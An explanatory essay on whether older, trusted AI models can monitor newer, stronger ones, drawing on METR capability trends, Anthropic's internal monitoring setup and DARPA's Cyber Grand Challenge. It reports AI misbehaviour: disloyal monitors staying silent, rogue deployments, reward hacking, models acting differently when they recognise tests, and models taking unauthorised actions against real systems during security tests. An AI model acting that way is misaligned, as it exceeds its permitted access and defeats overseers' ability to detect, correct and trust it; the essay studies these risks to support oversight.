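# Can trusted older AI systems keep pace with the newer systems they oversee?

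## What it means for an older AI to oversee a newer one

AI developers release a stronger model every few months, and the newest models produce more work than people have time to check. One proposal is to have an earlier model do part of the checking. The earlier model is weaker, but its developer understands it better and has more reason to trust it. This helps only if the earlier model can keep up with the one it checks.

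A company might use its newest model to write the software for a payment service. The model submits hundreds of changes a day, and the company's engineers can read only a handful, so last year's model reads each change first and decides whether it is safe to put into use. A dangerous change may be an honest mistake, or the newer model may have written it on purpose, which is the case that most worries safety researchers. In both cases, last year's model has to spot the danger in code it might not have been able to write.

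In the example, last year's model is the *overseer*, which is any model or person that checks another system's work or conduct, and this year's model is the *overseen model*. A *trusted model* is one that its developer judges very unlikely to deliberately work against them, though that judgement can be wrong. Trusted models are usually older and weaker. The *capability gap* is how far the overseen model exceeds the overseer on the tasks that matter. If the new model is much better at chemistry but no better at payment code, the company has no gap to worry about.

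Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of how a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who asked how to train AI with limited human attention. The weaker judge was at first a person, but in later work it is often another AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system supervise a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues analyse chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a procedure in production, so evidence of how well weaker overseers perform has to come from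 experiments and neighbouring fields.

### Reliable and able

An overseer can let a dangerous change through in two ways. It can notice the danger and keep quiet because its aims differ from its developer's, or it can have the aims its developer wants but miss the danger. A good overseer therefore needs both reliable aims and the ability to notice what matters. That ability includes avoiding *false positives*, which are alarms about harmless changes. An overseer that flags every change catches every flaw, but the engineers still have to read everything themselves.

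Proponents of trusted models expect weak models to meet the reliability requirement more easily than strong models, which are more capable. Developers who pick an older overseer give up some capability to get more reliability, and how much capability they give up depends on how far behind the older model is.

The two requirements also call for different evidence. A developer can measure ability by giving the overseer code with known flaws and counting how many it finds. Reliability is harder to test, since a model with the wrong aims might still behave well during tests. Evidence from software security is almost entirely about ability, so it can show that a weaker defender misses too much, but not that an older model deserves its developer's trust.

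### How fast the gap opens

The best-known measure of how quickly models improve comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person, so the horizon is not the time the model itself spends working.

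To get the number, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model on every task six times, then fits a curve that predicts success from task length. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, slightly simplified, the curve is

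log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b · log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, a is higher for abler models, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(a/b). For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, it comes to about four minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend holds, the newest model's horizon is 2^(m/3.6) times that of a model m months older. The table gives this ratio for several age gaps. Its last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the longer-run trend that METR (2026) still cited in January.

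| Age of the overseer | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times behind | 1.3 times behind |
| 6 months | 3.2 times behind | 1.8 times behind |
| 12 months | 10 times behind | 3.3 times behind |
| 24 months | about 100 times behind | about 11 times behind |

So at the current pace, the newer model's horizon is about 3 times that of a six-month-old overseer and about 10 times that of a year-old one. Comparing two actual measurements gives a smaller gap. In December 2025 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, and 27 hours is between five and six times that. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so a tenfold gap is still possible.

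The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error is less of a problem for judging an ageing overseer, because the ratio between two models' horizons matters more than either horizon alone, and an error that inflates both by the same factor cancels out.

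If b is the same for every model, as in the baseline version that Nguyen and Fithian use, each doubling between two models lowers the older one's log-odds of success (the left side of the formula) by b on every task. A year at the current pace puts the older model ten times behind and lowers its log-odds by 3.3b. The resulting difference in success rates is tiny on easy tasks, because both models nearly always succeed, but noticeable on tasks near the newer model's limit, where an overseer would be most useful.

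A tenfold gap in time horizon also reflects a larger difference in ability at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are not much easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, and longer tasks really are harder for AI beyond it, so a tenfold gap today probably reflects a larger difference in ability than it did in GPT-4's time.

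These figures all measure performance on software tasks rather than skill at oversight, and there are reasons to expect the two to differ. Judging work can be easier than producing it, in which case the older model is less outmatched than the table suggests. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Nobody has published a horizon for reviewing another model's code.

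The 50% threshold is also a poor fit for oversight. An overseer that misses half of the dangerous changes is inadequate, and METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot estimate horizons at 99% because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Running a weak overseer several times may not help much either. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the model's measured horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If oversight follows the same pattern, a given overseer will miss some flaws no matter how many times it checks.

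METR's November update included some work that depends on judgment, which is closer to what an overseer does. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. These results show how today's models perform, but not whether judgment improves more slowly than coding from one generation to the next, which is what matters for an older overseer.

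### Why look at security contests

Software security has had years of public contests, which research on oversight mostly lacks. In these contests, automated systems find and repair software flaws, and organisers score the results. None was designed to set an older model against a newer one, so anything they imply about capability gaps has to be inferred. The largest recent contest was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Its seven finalist teams built their systems over the same period on what DARPA (2025) called cutting-edge language models, so the systems differed mainly in design.

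They are relevant because the task is so close to the one in the payment example. An invented program that opens pictures will show what it involves. The program keeps room in memory for a row of 1,000 dots, and it fills the row like this:

```
n = number of dots in the row, as stated in the file
copy n dots from the file into the row
```

This works for ordinary pictures, but the program uses whatever number the file states without checking it. If a file states 5,000, the program writes past the end of the row, overwrites whatever is stored next to it, and most likely crashes. A carefully prepared file might make it do something worse. The missing check is therefore a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not.

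The file that states 5,000 is a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real. *Fuzzing* can find such a file by generating a great many inputs, here altered picture files, and checking which ones make the program fail. It would expose this flaw quickly because any large number triggers it, but it can run for a very long time without finding a flaw that needs an unusual combination of values. A flaw is a *zero-day* until the program's maintainers learn of it.

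The repair, or *patch*, is one line placed before the copying:

```
if n is greater than 1,000, refuse the file
```

A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking the program. For example, a line that made a picture viewer refuse every file would remove the vulnerability, but the viewer could no longer open pictures.

A *cyber reasoning system* finds a flaw, proves that it exists and writes the patch without human help. DARPA has sponsored two contests for such systems. The first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, held its final in 2016. DARPA wanted it to produce automated defences that work as fast as attackers do. The second, AIxCC, added language models and used software that people depend on. *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) is an early account of the rules by Trail of Bits, a security firm that competed. It gives the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system,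 as an example of the programs that organisers modified for the contest.

A slide from an AIxCC presentation adapts a remark by the magician Teller: sometimes a vulnerability is just a bug that someone has spent more time on than anybody would reasonably expect. If that is right, whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends partly on who is searching. A stronger model that spends longer on a bug can find a way to exploit it, even if an older model would dismiss it as harmless.

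The contests are worth studying mainly because the organisers planted flaws in the programs and can count the ones a system misses. The company in the payment example can't easily count its overseer's misses, because in ordinary use a change that the overseer has wrongly approved looks just like a safe one. The AIxCC (2025) rules also provide for automatic checks of submissions and for tests that a patched program still works. However, real programs also contain flaws that the organisers didn't plant, which the same rules treat separately as zero-days. Organisers can confirm the zero-days that some system finds, but they can't count the ones that every system missed.

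## The case for using earlier models as overseers

In 2022, OpenAI developed plans for AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that researchers could build a system good enough to help them find better techniques for alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its developers intend, and then use those techniques on the next system. They would not have to solve alignment once and for all. His December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, adds two nearer-term steps: better training on human feedback, and AI that helps people judge a model's work.

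In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to carry out the plan. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, discussed it in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety. The team meant to solve alignment for superhuman AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a person and having it work out the rest. That researcher would align a somewhat stronger system, which would align the next. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the effort but disbanded the team in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever left.

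Under superalignment, each model would have helped make its successor safe. An overseer has an easier job, since it only has to notice when the successor does something wrong. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, even this job is too hard for the overseer. A company has its model Agent-3 help watch the stronger Agent-4, but Agent-3 understands Agent-4's internal reasoning no better than people understand Agent-3's, and Agent-4 turns out to be working against the company.

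Supporters of using older models as overseers give four reasons. An older model may be too weak to carry out a hidden plan, and its developer has had longer to study it. It may also be cheap enough to read all of the newer model's output, and checking work is often easier than producing it.

### Too weak to hide a plan

The most detailed public argument that a model is safe because it is weak is Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage (2025), which concerns Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's newest models. Anthropic found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide what it had done, even when told to. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was also poor at this. If these findings are right, weaker models should be safer still.

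Anthropic had only limited confidence that its tests revealed everything the models could do. Weaker models are also not always easier to catch. In one test, Opus 4 was easier to catch than the weaker Sonnet 3.7 when both reasoned in writing.

A more basic difficulty is that a disloyal overseer needs very little skill. It can let a dangerous change through just by not reporting it, whereas sabotaging a research project takes many steps, and Anthropic considered its evidence less reassuring about one-off actions than about long plans. The overseer would still need some judgement to behave well in every test and stay silent only when it mattered. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4, acting as a monitor, would deliberately ignore clear misbehaviour. Opus 4 passed a few small tests of this, but they were easy to recognise as tests, so most of Anthropic's confidence came from other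 evidence about the model's goals.

The argument from weakness will probably stop working for new models before it stops working for old ones. Anthropic still relies on it for its newest systems. The main argument on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical reading, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this is probably true for now but expects it to become less true. An old model does not gain abilities over time, though researchers may discover abilities they had missed. So a model that really was too weak to deceive its developer in 2025 should still be too weak in 2027.

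### A longer record

Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7, sometimes alongside other models, to run and score many of its tests of Opus 4. It trusted Sonnet 3.7 mainly because of dozens of hours of human review, but it also drew some assurance from the model's record. Sonnet 3.7 was very widely used, and Anthropic's staff and independent researchers had spent several person-years looking for signs of dangerous aims in it. Its behaviour showed no major change between testing and release, whereas a model that behaved well only during tests would probably act differently once it was confident that they were over.

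Anthropic also used this record as evidence about Opus 4, because it judged the two models similar enough in design and scale for experience with one to be a partial guide to the other. METR (2026) gave weight to a much shorter record when it reviewed Anthropic's case for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that model's misaligned actions was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

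Studying a model for a long time can also reveal reasons to distrust it. Sonnet 3.7 tended to *reward hack*, meaning it earned credit in training without doing the task, and Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it noticed this only late in training. According to the 2025 report, training also probably discouraged both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning, and staff misunderstandings about this became clear only when METR asked. Anthropic moved away from the practice in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which makes the newer models easier to trust on this point.

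An older model's good record can also omit incidents that its developer failed to find. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a security test that January. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and that staff came across them while assembling material for METR. By then Opus 4.6 was monitoring other models inside Anthropic. The incident does not show that Opus 4.6 would be a disloyal monitor, but Anthropic had trusted it with that job without knowing about the incident.

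### Cheap enough to read everything

In its 2025 report, Anthropic argued that a simple automated monitor would probably catch most of the failures it was worried about, even if the monitor used a much weaker model than Opus 4. If the monitor could also stop the model it was watching, the company thought the risk might fall by more than a factor of ten. This makes a weak overseer economically attractive, because a cheap model can read far more than an expensive one for the same money.

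Reading every transcript is still hard in practice. After the January incident came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total.

Newer models can also monitor conversations with little extra computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The conversation is already in the model's working memory, so the model only has to process a short instruction and write a few words. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the model oversees itself, there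 is no capability gap, and the method improves with each new model. But it looks for misuse by customers. Using it to check the model's own loyalty would be circular, a problem that a separate trusted model is supposed to solve.

### Easier to check than to produce

Checking is easy for someone who has a file that crashes the picture-opening program from the previous section, because they can open it and watch the crash. The principle may not hold when the task is to confirm that no such file exists, which can be harder than writing the program. An overseer reviewing code has to confirm something of that kind, unless the overseen model gives it evidence that it can check.

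Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* includes other exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A listener objected that digital signatures work the other way, since they are very hard to forge and anyone can verify them. Leike claimed only that the rule holds for academic research, including alignment research.

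Critics reply that a developer who picks whatever looks best to a reviewer will also pick work that is good at fooling the reviewer. One answer is to make the reviewer strict. It can reject many good proposals as long as it accepts almost no bad ones, because an AI can always produce more. The payment company could have last year's model send back every doubtful change for another attempt, which would use computing time but little of the engineers' time. This works only if the overseer can tell good changes from bad ones at least some of the time, because otherwise each new attempt is another chance for a bad change to get through.

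### Which model checks which

Anthropic has published the most specific account of its practice. The table shows how it monitored its own staff's use of AI in the period up to July 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Opus 4.6 received only what the overseen model wrote, while Opus 4.8 also received the instructions given to that model.

| Internal traffic | Overseer | Share read |
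|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | all |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Another automated stage removed false positives and passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers. In August, Anthropic extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

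The models under watch were considerably stronger than their overseers. They included Claude Mythos 5 and its unreleased successor, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Opus 4.6 was further behind. Mowshowitz estimates that the step from Opus 4.6 to the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was worth several normal releases. Mythos 5 and Model 2 came after Mythos Preview.

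Anthropic does use weaker models to watch stronger ones, as the proposal recommends, but the weaker models are not always older. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, seven weeks after its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the stronger Mythos Preview. Cost could explain the choice just as well as trust does, because a company that has models read this much text has good reason to avoid using its most expensive one.

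Anthropic has also used overseers that were as capable as the models they checked. In 2025 a Claude model reviewed proposed changes to part of the company's shared code, looking for common errors, security flaws and changes that did something other than their stated purpose. Sonnet 3.7 was the reviewer when Opus 4 first came into use, but Anthropic later switched to newer models, including Opus 4 itself for a time. More recently, Fable 5 assessed its own conversations.

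In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI lists several stages of oversight, starting with probes that read signals inside the model, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, with people responding at the end. The probes at least partly avoid the question of which model to trust, because they read the overseen model's internal activity and don't rely on a second model, but the question still applies to the reviewer and the agent. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of AI agents working inside the companies. A company's internal models tend to include its newest, so this practice could easily lead developers away from older overseers.

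Evidence about Google comes from METR, an outside organization that studied monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies in general plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge. That is a reason for Google to monitor its agents, but it does not show whether an older model should do it.

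### Trust without proof

Nobody can yet reliably identify a model's aims by examining its internals, so developers have to infer them from tests and past behaviour. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators, working inside the company, to test separately whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a rogue deployment and whether they can be trusted. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

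Outside checks have been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. In its earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

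Defenders of the proposal can answer that it does not require proof that the overseer is loyal, because a disloyal overseer does harm mainly when the model it oversees is also doing something dangerous. If each model has a 5% chance of having dangerous aims, and the two chances are independent, the chance that both have them is 0.25%. But if one cause, such as a mistake in training, would affect both models, that chance could be as high as 5%, and the overseer would then add no protection against deliberate harm.

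### Models from one family

The overseer and the model it oversees usually come from the same company, which often trains them on similar data by similar methods. This creates a tension in Anthropic's 2025 argument. The more alike Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 are, the better evidence one's record provides about the other, but the more likely both are to overlook the same danger. The overseer can miss honest mistakes for the same reason. If the payment company's new model doesn't recognise that a piece of code is unsafe, last year's model may well have the same gap in its knowledge.

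Some flaws do recur within a model family. Anthropic found that the written reasoning of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 omitted, to a similar degree, important influences on their behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes played the part of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. Anthropic largely removed the behaviour, but Mowshowitz's list of problems in the August 2026 report includes repeated training on such transcripts.

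A developer could use another company's model as the overseer. The overseer would then have different training, but it would have to read the developer's most sensitive work. Models from different companies may also share some flaws. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

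Another answer is to use checks that involve no language model. Anthropic runs automatic tests to confirm that its security rules still hold after a change, for instance that two machines that should not exchange data still can't. These tests do not share a model's blind spots, but they miss anything that nobody thought to specify.

### Replacing the overseer

Because an old model's abilities stay fixed, it will miss more as the models it checks improve, and eventually its developer has to replace it. Anthropic used at least four Claude models as monitors or code reviewers in little more than a year: Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The developer has to decide again whether to trust each new one. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. When Anthropic finished its pilot report in October 2025, the report's argument already did not cover Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

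The Superalignment plan proposed moving in small steps, with each trusted model helping to evaluate a slightly stronger one, similar to the chains that Engels and colleagues analyse. The risk accumulates with each step. If each replacement has a 5% chance of being untrustworthy even when all the earlier ones were trustworthy, the chance that four in a row are trustworthy is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Developers can lower the risk by testing every new overseer directly, so that trust in it does not depend only on its predecessor's assessment. Anthropic did some of this with Opus 4, which its staff questioned and tested for hundreds of hours.

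Direct testing is becoming less informative because newer models more often recognise a test and act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's own figures from audits that examine a model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 32% of test transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic has not shown whether that awareness makes the models behave better or worse, or by how much. This favours keeping an older overseer for longer, since its test results are probably easier to believe.

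The people who review an overseer's warnings have to keep up as well. Anthropic rebuilt its tools for spotting bad behaviour in training with each generation of models, but by spring 2026 the tools were flagging problems faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. A better overseer would not have helped in those cases, because the existing one had already found the problem.

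A developer that switches early gets a more capable overseer, but one with a short track record. By mid-July 2026, the end of the period that Anthropic's August report covers, Opus 4.8 was already one of the company's two main monitors, though it had been out for only seven weeks.

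## Contests in which automated systems attack and defend

The Cyber Grand Challenge was the first of DARPA's two contests for cyber reasoning systems. In its final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines spent a little over nine hours attacking one another's software and repairing their own. The rules barred people from helping them. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive, records 96 rounds. DARPA awarded the top three teams $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

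The machines relied mainly on fuzzing and on *symbolic execution*, which works out what input would lead a program to a given point. They did not use language models. The contest is still relevant to whether a weaker defender can hold out, because the seven machines differed widely in ability and attacked one another directly. They also lost points for every patch, whereas a defender in most security tests loses nothing by patching too much.

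### The price of a patch

The organisers wrote 82 programs, some of them in several parts, and planted at least one flaw in each. Each program stayed in play for at least ten rounds, and every machine ran its own copy. To score an attack, a machine had to submit a proof of vulnerability that either crashed a rival's copy in a controlled way or read four bytes from a protected part of its memory.

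Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, gives the score for one program in one round as:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a patch breaks the program, slows it down or makes it use more memory. Security is 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation is 1 + n/6, where n is the number of the six rivals whose copies the machine exploited.

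A machine that kept its program fully working and secure while exploiting all six rivals scored 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400. A machine that neither attacked nor patched still scored 200 if nobody exploited its copy and 100 if somebody did. Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, during which the machine scored nothing for it. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written from the organisers' side, explains that this was meant to imitate the real harm done by downtime. Rivals could also download the patch and study it during that round.

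These rules set a break-even point. Suppose a machine has no working attack of its own on a program. A patch costs it 200 points for the round offline. If the patched program then runs at availability a for the remaining r rounds, the patch costs another 200(1 − a)r. In return, the machine gains 100 points for each of the k rounds in which a rival would otherwise have exploited the program. The patch pays only if

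100k > 200 + 200(1 − a)r

A flawless patch (a = 1) therefore has to prevent attacks in at least three rounds, and a patch that leaves availability at 0.95 with 15 rounds left has to prevent them in at least four.

The qualifying event, a year earlier, had penalised idle machines much more heavily. The organisers attacked every program with their own proofs, and a machine that blocked none of them scored zero. In the final, only rivals' attacks counted, so a flaw lowered a machine's score only if another machine could exploit it.

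### Why doing nothing scored so well

Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected its rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifying event. The team therefore set its machine, Mechanical Phish, to patch every program, which would have made sense if the estimate had been right.

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs, but had to withdraw 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. In testing, fewer than 2% of patches had caused such problems. Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone and finished third with 254,452.

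The team then worked out what other strategies would have scored:

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, and patch nearly everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack, and patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |

Shellphish estimated that it could have switched its machine off and still won $750,000. A separate analysis of DARPA's raw data gives an idle machine a higher score than Shellphish did, at 258,500. The estimates differ because Shellphish assumed that once a rival had exploited a program, it would exploit the idle machine's copy in every later round. The separate analysis deducts points only for rounds in which an attack on that program succeeded against at least one machine.

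Both estimates may overstate the idle machine's score. Some teams may have withheld exploits because all their rivals had already patched the flaw, and other exploits may have failed against every patched copy but would have worked on an unpatched one. Team Shellphish doubts that teams withheld many, since the winning machine, Mayhem, patched only 10 programs and so remained open to most attacks. But in the team's estimate, the idle machine beats Mechanical Phish by only 1,226 points, and it would have fallen behind if rivals had exploited it in 13 more cases, counting each program in each round separately.

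The result was mainly due to weak attackers. According to Price and colleagues, the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs. Auto (2017), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes the organiser Chris Eagle as saying that the machines found unintended flaws in at least five of those 20. The seven machines proved no flaws in the other 62 programs, although every program contained one. They noticed more flaws than they could prove. Mechanical Phish, for example, found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced only 15 working exploits, partly because of errors in its own software.

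Because so few attacks succeeded, whether patching everything was worthwhile depended on how good the patches were. In DARPA's data, a program that anyone exploited was successfully attacked in about 13 rounds on average. Using that figure in the formula, a flawless patch installed before the first attack is worthwhile if the chance that rivals will exploit the program is above about 15%. If the patch lowers availability to 0.95 for 15 rounds, the chance has to be above 27%. Rivals actually exploited 20 of 82 programs, or 24%, so patching everything could have been narrowly worthwhile, but only with patches that almost never broke or slowed anything.

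### What patching did protect

Shellphish's patches did make its programs safer. Rivals exploited 12 of Mechanical Phish's programs, the fewest for any machine, compared with 14 to 18 for each of the others. Davidson, whose team built the runner-up, Xandra, calculated how many points each machine gained or lost by defending. The last two columns of the table separate the programs nobody exploited from those somebody did.

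| Machine | Final score | Own programs exploited by rivals | Points from defending unexploited programs | Points from defending exploited programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 16 | −477 | +8,849 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 14 | −13,441 | +15,071 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 12 | −25,308 | +13,162 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 15 | −10,901 | +473 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 16 | −25,385 | +8,188 |
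| Jima | 246,437 | 18 | −10,903 | +244 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 17 | −27,971 | +3,280 |

Every machine gained points by defending programs that somebody exploited and lost points by defending the rest. On balance, defence raised the scores of Mayhem and Xandra and lowered those of the other five. Similarly, an overseer's false positives can cost a company more than the flaws it catches would have.

Mayhem and Xandra succeeded in different ways. Mayhem defended little, and Davidson ranks it sixth of seven for security but first for availability. Xandra ranked first for security and second for availability, and a rival got past its defences only once, on one program for one round. A machine with good enough patches could therefore escape the trade-off and gain from defending widely, though Xandra gained less this way than Mayhem did by defending little.

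Mayhem was less active partly because a fault stopped it from playing for most of the second half. It made its last successful attack in round 49. Over the remaining 46 rounds it scored about 125,000 points, almost exactly what an idle machine would have scored. Xandra kept playing and scored only about 1,500 points more than Mayhem over those rounds.

The scores are a poor guide to how able the machines were. Jima exploited only two programs and lost control of more of its own programs than any other machine, yet its score was within 9% of the winner's. Measurement errors could also have changed most of the ranking. Availability should have been the same for every team in each program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, but the teams' averages differed by up to 1.6 percentage points. Team Shellphish calculate that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' measurements would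 have changed the scores by more than the gap between second and third place, though Mayhem would still have won.

Mechanical Phish lost many points in one episode that had little to do with whether patching was a good idea. After it patched a program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed, and it withdrew every patch. For three rounds it scored between about 1,000 and 1,600 points a round, when an idle machine would have scored 2,900. Shellphish blamed interference in the organisers' measurements. Price and colleagues describe what looks like the same episode, without naming the team, and blame one of the team's own programs, which used so much processing time that it slowed the others running beside it.

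### Knowing where the attack will come

A defender that patches only the programs its rivals will exploit avoids most of the penalty for patching, but it has to know which ones those are. In theory, Shellphish's best strategy was to patch a program right after attacking it, because rivals might copy an exploit once they had seen it. The strategy also helps identify which programs to patch, because a flaw that one machine can exploit is more likely to be one that others can exploit too. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the 20 programs that any machine exploited, so patching only those 15 would have covered three-quarters of the 20.

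The strategy would have done much less for a weaker machine. Jima, from a two-person University of Idaho team, exploited two of the 20, so it would have patched those two and left the other 18 open. A defender that is worse at attacking than its opponents is therefore worse at guessing what they will attack. An older model reviewing a newer one's code has the same handicap if it can't tell which of the flaws it notices are dangerous.

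Price and colleagues recommend that a machine wait to patch its program until it sees that a rival has exploited it. Because only 20 programs were exploited, this would have scored higher than patching in advance. Waiting takes less foresight, but the machine has to recognise a successful attack, which Team Shellphish found very difficult. A crash might mean that a rival had broken in, or only that it had tried. The defender also has to accept the first intrusion. In Las Vegas that meant losing 100 points a round, which was worth it to avoid needless patches. For the payment company in the earlier example, however, the first intrusion might empty its customers' accounts.

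The scoring rules also influenced the kind of patches the machines wrote. The organisers wanted precise repairs, so they penalised patches that used extra time or memory. But they had also padded the small programs with unneeded data and calculations to make the measurements steadier. Teams discovered that they could delete this padding and use the freed time and memory for general-purpose protection, which makes many flaws harder to exploit without repairing any of them. This is no drawback for a defender that cannot find the flaws, but it means that a program that resisted attack in the final might still have contained the flaw.

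Some teams protected themselves by deception. One added an easily found flaw to most of its patched programs, in a place that no attack could reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. But Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by mistake, even though every patch was open to inspection. Shellphish considered rivals' patched programs too dangerous to analyse closely, because teams could add code that crashed or slowed the analysis tools.

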